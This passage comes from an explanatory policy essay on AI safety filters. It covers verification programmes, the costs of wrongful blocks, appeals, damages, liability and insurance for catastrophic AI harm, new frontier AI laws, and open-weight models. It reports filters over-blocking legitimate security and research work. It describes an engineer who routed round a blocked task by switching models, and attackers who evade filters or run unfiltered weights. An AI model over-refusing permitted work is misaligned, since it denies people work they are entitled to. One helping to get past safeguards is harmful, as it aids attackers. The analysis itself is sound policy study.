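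Verification also produces false positives. A security researcher writes in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that Anthropic approved them instantly, while OpenAI turned them down even though they had passed its identity check. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users, who must reapply with no guarantee of approval.

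Vetting for biology is separate, and Anthropic's cybersecurity programme doesn't loosen the company's biology filters. Anthropic offers Mythos to life scientists through another programme. In the summer, it also told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology filters might get exemptions. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers," but its life science programme accepts only select institutions.

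Some people would rather switch models than apply for verification. In the blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026), a software engineer describes how Claude found a security flaw in the engineer's own product before a filter interrupted the work. The engineer objected to handing over an ID, giving up control of company data and waiting for approval, and finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic says programmers don't need verification for everyday secure development, so this looks like over-blocking even by the company's own standard.

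The time and money people spend applying are part of the harm of over-blocking, but false-positive rates don't measure them. Suppose an application takes three hours of someone's time, valued at $60 an hour, and requires a $50 security key. The total is $230, so if each wrongful block costs that person $2, applying is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 115 blocks.

The number of requests each user sends can also change whether vetting makes sense overall. In the earlier example, vetting the users who sent half of the million requests reduced total harm by about $16,500. If each of them sent 10,000 requests, 50 people would have to apply, at a total cost of $11,500. If each sent 1,000, 500 people would have to apply, and the total cost of $115,000 would far exceed the benefit. Verified access therefore suits heavy users much better than people with an occasional question.

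### Notice, reasons and deadlines

A user who doesn't know about a block can't correct it. Requiring companies to tell users about every block would take little effort, and most filters already do this. The main objection is that attackers learn from it too, but a refusal is obvious anyway.

Detailed reasons are riskier because attackers can use them too. In the earlier example, 100 attackers each make up to ten attempts against the middle setting, and about 65 get through. If knowing exactly what triggered the filter raised their chance per attempt from 10 to 15 percent, about 80 would get through. At $10,000 each, the extra harm would be $150,000, while all the wrongful blocks in that example cost only $20,000. For a filter against insults, where a miss might cost $20, the extra harm would be $300, and detailed reasons could easily be worthwhile.

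A company could reduce the risk by naming only the category of harm, as OpenAI did for the fashion image, and giving details only to vetted users. European law leaves some room for this. Husovec notes that reasons have to be as specific as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, and that companies needn't explain themselves to people who spread deceptive commercial content in bulk.

Deadlines for appeals would help most with closed accounts and refused applications. For single requests, human review of all the roughly 10,000 blocks in the example would cost $30,000 at $3 each, which is more than the harm the blocks do. If only 2 percent of blocked users appealed, review would cost about $600, and those users would probably be the ones who had lost the most. The company would still need a quick route for emergencies, such as letting a hospital administrator vouch for a doctor.

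### Refunds, published rates and damages

Refunds are easy to justify when a company has charged for a block it later finds was wrong. Anthropic could keep charging for some blocked biology requests as a deterrent and refund customers who appeal successfully. This wouldn't make up for lost time, but it would stop customers from paying for the developer's mistakes.

Published false-positive rates would help customers such as hospitals compare models before they buy, and would give people evidence for discrimination claims. Publishing a separate rate for each profession, like the limits suggested earlier for a regulator's test, would answer a possible objection from developers that an overall rate could mislead customers.

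Damages are the most contentious proposal. The objection is that they could push developers to loosen their filters too far, but it is much weaker where developers also pay for misses. In the earlier example, a developer liable for every miss would move from the strict setting to the less harmful middle one if each wrongful block cost it more than about $1.25. It already loses 20 cents of business on each wrongful block, so average damages of about $1.05 would be enough.

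But few people would sue over $2. If one in ten blocked users filed a claim, each would have to be paid about $10.50 to have the same effect on the developer. That is five times the typical loss, so it would encourage people to provoke blocks for the money. Courts could avoid this by awarding damages only for large, provable losses, such as those of a business that had to close for a week because a developer wrongly suspended its account and ignored its appeal.

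## Who should decide when one miss could be catastrophic?

The threat of damages deters a developer only weakly when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Writers who otherwise disagree about AI liability mostly accept that such disasters may call for safety standards set in advance. But the main duties in the new American and European laws on advanced AI let the developer choose a filter's error rates. People can also run open-weight models without the developer's filter.

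### Why liability weakens for extreme harm

A company can't lose more than it has. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures, and the table shows the price of each set plus the expected damage. When the developer weighs the damage under strict liability, it counts only the chance of losing its own $5 billion.

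| Safety measures | Price | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2 percent | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive measures, but the developer would choose the basic ones. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence works better here, because a developer that takes more care is more likely to owe nothing. With these numbers, the developer would adopt the advanced measures if courts required them, since $50 million is less than $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive measures, it would still choose the basic ones and accept the risk of bankruptcy.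 A company worth far more than $5 billion has more to lose, so the problem arises only with larger disasters.

For filters, this can reverse the usual effect of strict liability. A developer that pays for every miss but bears only a tenth of the harm from wrongful blocks normally blocks too much. But if a disaster would do more than ten times as much damage as the developer could pay for, the developer would bear less than a tenth of that harm too, so it would set its filter too loose. For a developer with $5 billion in assets, that threshold is $50 billion of damage.

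Extreme harm can also be hard to trace. After an epidemic, investigators would have to connect a virus to a person, and that person to a conversation with a particular model. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that even with proof, judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an enormous bill unfair or harmful to society. A final judgment can take years or even decades. In the meantime, a developer that expects to go bankrupt may take bigger risks, because only a large profit could save it.

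Lawsuits can also discourage developers from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for advanced AI because the companies that build it have much of the expertise needed to understand its risks. Anthropic discovered and disclosed the eleven-month gap in its own biological weapons filters. A company more worried about lawsuits might have investigated less thoroughly.

### Making developers pay for near misses

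*Your AI Breaks It?*, by Touro University law professor Weil, compares developing advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Those activities are already subject to strict liability, and Weil would treat AI developers the same way. Under negligence, he argues, a developer that did the standard safety tests probably wouldn't be liable if someone got around its safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

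Strict liability alone doesn't solve the bankruptcy problem, so Weil would add punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a filter lets through a request about a virus, and the attacker makes 20 people ill but could easily have started a pandemic. The developer would compensate those 20 people and also pay for the risk of a pandemic.

The size of the extra payment depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and 1,000 near misses occur for each one, the developer should pay $1 billion per near miss. If only ten occur, it should pay $100 billion each time, which could bankrupt it. Weil acknowledges that his approach works poorly if near misses are rare, and says lawmakers might then need to consider requiring AI systems to be approved in advance, as medicines are by the US Food and Drug Administration.

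Near misses may well be rare for biological weapons. If the police arrest an attacker before anyone gets ill, nobody has an injury to sue over, even though the filter failed. Weil also concedes that companies might work hard to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent catastrophes. For example, a developer could get better at catching clumsy amateurs while still missing the skilled attackers who could do the most damage. He would therefore base the punitive damages on how closely the smaller harm and the larger risk rise and fall together.

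In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) also proposes that lawmakers require developers to carry liability insurance and put part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The required coverage would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk he gave.

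### Keeping negligence and adding regulation

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule because a developer captures only part of the benefit its model brings to society. A model that is good at finding security flaws might help some attackers but help defenders more. Negligence, unlike strict liability, lets a court consider that benefit when deciding whether releasing the model was reasonable.

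The two professors also disagree about what negligence covers. Weil says courts usually ask narrow questions, such as whether a driver was speeding, rather than whether the trip was worth the danger. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for instance, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If other courts agree, a developer whose filter can't control a dangerous capability couldn't defend itself just by saying no better filter existed.

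Ramakrishnan suggests several ways lawmakers could strengthen liability. They could impose extra damages on developers that didn't investigate their own failures, or make executives personally liable for some catastrophes if the company hadn't hired independent experts to examine its risks. They could also penalise a developer if it left out a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and a catastrophe followed. Applied to filter thresholds, this last rule could push every company towards the strictest setting in the industry, whether or not the extra blocking was worthwhile.

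Ramakrishnan concludes that even with these changes, liability isn't enough. He wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to check, before anything goes wrong, that developers are investigating and reducing their risks. In 2024 he had written that detailed safety rules might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with Ramakrishnan and his co-authors, who had given liability a secondary role.

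### The fear of stifling software

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues that software has driven American growth for two decades partly because software companies have been so hard to sue. The essay warns that broad liability could bring this "to a dramatic halt." It adds that vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers have also benefited from limits on liability. These examples make the concern plausible, but they don't show how much innovation a given amount of liability would prevent.

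The essay's main alternative is to let AI companies and their business customers divide losses by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. A florist would get more generous terms than a hospital. Participating developers would be protected from lawsuits, and the contracts could include compensation for outsiders. But those outsiders wouldn't take part in the negotiations, so lawmakers would have to make sure the compensation was adequate.

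For catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic, Hyperdimensional suggests shared insurance schemes or narrow technical standards rather than contracts alone. It says managers tend to ignore losses that large, so liability is only a weak incentive to prevent them. The sceptic of liability, its strongest supporter and the defender of negligence therefore all allow some rules set in advance. They disagree more about ordinary harms, and about how soon those rules are needed.

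### Will insurers cover the losses?

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers sell it. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they often covered AI losses by default. That began to change in January 2026, when the organisation that drafts standard American policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One excludes bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). An attorney quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) sees more and more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions.

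Many insurance policies still don't address AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard, where this omission could lead to disputes over claims. Differences in coverage matter for small deployers. In the earlier example, a stranger used a garden shop's chatbot to poison a neighbour, and the shop had only $60,000. If the shop's policy excludes injuries from generative AI, the neighbour can't count on its insurer to pay damages beyond that amount.

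Insurers worry that one AI error can produce thousands of claims at once. Lyons gives the example of a factory camera system that approves a whole batch of defective products. Similarly, a way around one developer's filter might work on every product that uses that developer's model, so an insurer couldn't rely on premiums from customers without losses to cover the claims of the others.

Developers have trouble buying enough insurance themselves. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one source said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only 0.15 percent of the cost of the disaster in Ramakrishnan's example. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself.

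Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the same filing's mention of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Companies list even unlikely dangers in these filings, so this isn't a forecast. But if lawmakers required more insurance than anyone would sell, they would effectively ban whatever the requirement covered.

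Insurance could still improve safety up to the amount insurers will cover. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI explains that a homeowner has too little reason to fireproof a house because the neighbours get some of the benefit, while a company that insures the whole street gains from protecting every house. An insurer that covered several developers might likewise pay for research on better classifiers. But an insurer that paid only for misses would have a reason to demand strict filters.

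### What the new laws require

The table summarises the main state and European rules for the most advanced models. The details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

| Law | Timing | Main duties and powers |
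|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Large developers undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028 |
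| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers |

None of these duties sets a maximum miss rate for a filter or requires developers to count the harmless requests their filters block. A developer could put both numbers in its safety framework for an auditor to check. Without them, an auditor could confirm that a filter was running but would have little basis for calling it too strict or too loose. Officials will learn about some misses from incident reports, but not about a vaccine project that a filter delayed.

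The penalties also vary greatly. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer under strict liability would prefer the comprehensive measures only if choosing the basic ones were sure to bring a penalty of at least $145 million. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The EU can fine a company 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic reported about $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, and 3 percent of that half-year's revenue is about $490 million. The EU could therefore enforce a demanding standard for filters if it adopted one.

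### What experts say about who should set thresholds

Researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society between September and October 2024 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

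| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the choice (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56). The questions covered thresholds in general, such as how much risk is acceptable or which abilities call for extra safeguards, not the score at which a filter acts. About a quarter of the experts didn't answer the question of who should set thresholds. Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

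Still, a panel could set only the minimum detection rate and the limit on wrongful blocks for the secret test suggested earlier, and let developers choose a threshold that meets both. If filters had to catch 95 percent of the harmful requests about biological weapons, for instance, only the strict setting of the three compared earlier would pass.

A shared minimum would also ease competitive pressure. Anthropic told investors that delaying or restricting a model for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position. If every developer had to meet the same standard, a careful company would lose fewer customers to a careless one.

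### The case against state control

Governments may know too little to set the minimum well. Weil argues that developers understand their systems' abilities and weaknesses far better than regulators do. According to another essay from the Institute for Law & AI, regulators' lack of expertise makes liability more attractive, because liability gives companies a reason to use what they know without requiring everyone to agree on the risk beforehand. That reasoning is convincing for fraud, where courts will see many cases, but much weaker for a pandemic, because the first case could be the disaster.

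Developers can also influence the officials who regulate them. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are somewhat harder to influence, because many judges in different states hear cases. If lawmakers have to choose between regulation and liability, they still prefer regulation, with liability as a supplement.

A government might also use its power over filters to restrict lawful speech. In June 2026, the US government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which returned with a stricter cybersecurity filter. An official with similar power could press for stricter filters on questions about protests, abortion or a war, and a company might comply rather than lose weeks of sales. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by limiting the regulator's authority to a short list of threats, such as biological weapons, and requiring it to publish every demand it makes.

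Regulators also have a reason to pay more attention to misses than to wrongful blocks. After an attack, journalists and legislators will ask who approved the filter. If a treatment arrives two years late because a filter blocked the researchers, probably nobody will know. This may have made regulators too cautious about nuclear power, because people notice a reactor accident more readily than deaths from air pollution. Weil says liability and regulation together have almost entirely stifled nuclear power's development in the US, although it has proved much safer than coal or gas. High construction costs probably contributed as well.

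### Models that run without the developer's filter

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download and run the models. The developer can supply a filter with such an open-weight model, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

This reduces the benefit of a strict threshold on other models. In an earlier example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster made the strict setting best. If more than a fifth of the attackers it blocked could get equally good help from an open-weight model, the middle setting would be best again. The skilled attackers who worry Anthropic most are probably the most able to run a model themselves. A strict filter is therefore most useful while its model can do something dangerous that open-weight models can't. Even a few months' delay might give defenders time to fix software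 or prepare medical countermeasures.

Open-weight models also complicate liability. Victims will find it harder to prove that a stricter filter would have prevented their injury if the attacker could have used an open-weight model instead. If the attacker did use one, the victim may be unable to prove which one, because nobody kept a record of the conversation. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to publish weights, since developers are easier to hold responsible for a model that runs on their own servers. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court could find that publishing the weights was careless.

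A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can put a filter around it, so it is usually better placed than the original developer to prevent that filter's errors. When an attacker runs the model on a private computer, no company controls a threshold. The developer's choice to publish the weights is then the decision that matters, and the developer can't reverse it once people have downloaded them. A public minimum for these models would therefore have to cover what they can do without any filter, which regulators would have to test before release.

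Experts disagree about whether open models should have separate thresholds. In the 2024 survey, participants from the private sector leaned against the idea (−0.42), while the others leaned in favour (0.52). A country that adopted such thresholds would still have trouble with models published abroad. Weil notes that courts may be unable to collect damages from a foreign developer with few assets in the country, and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability judgments.
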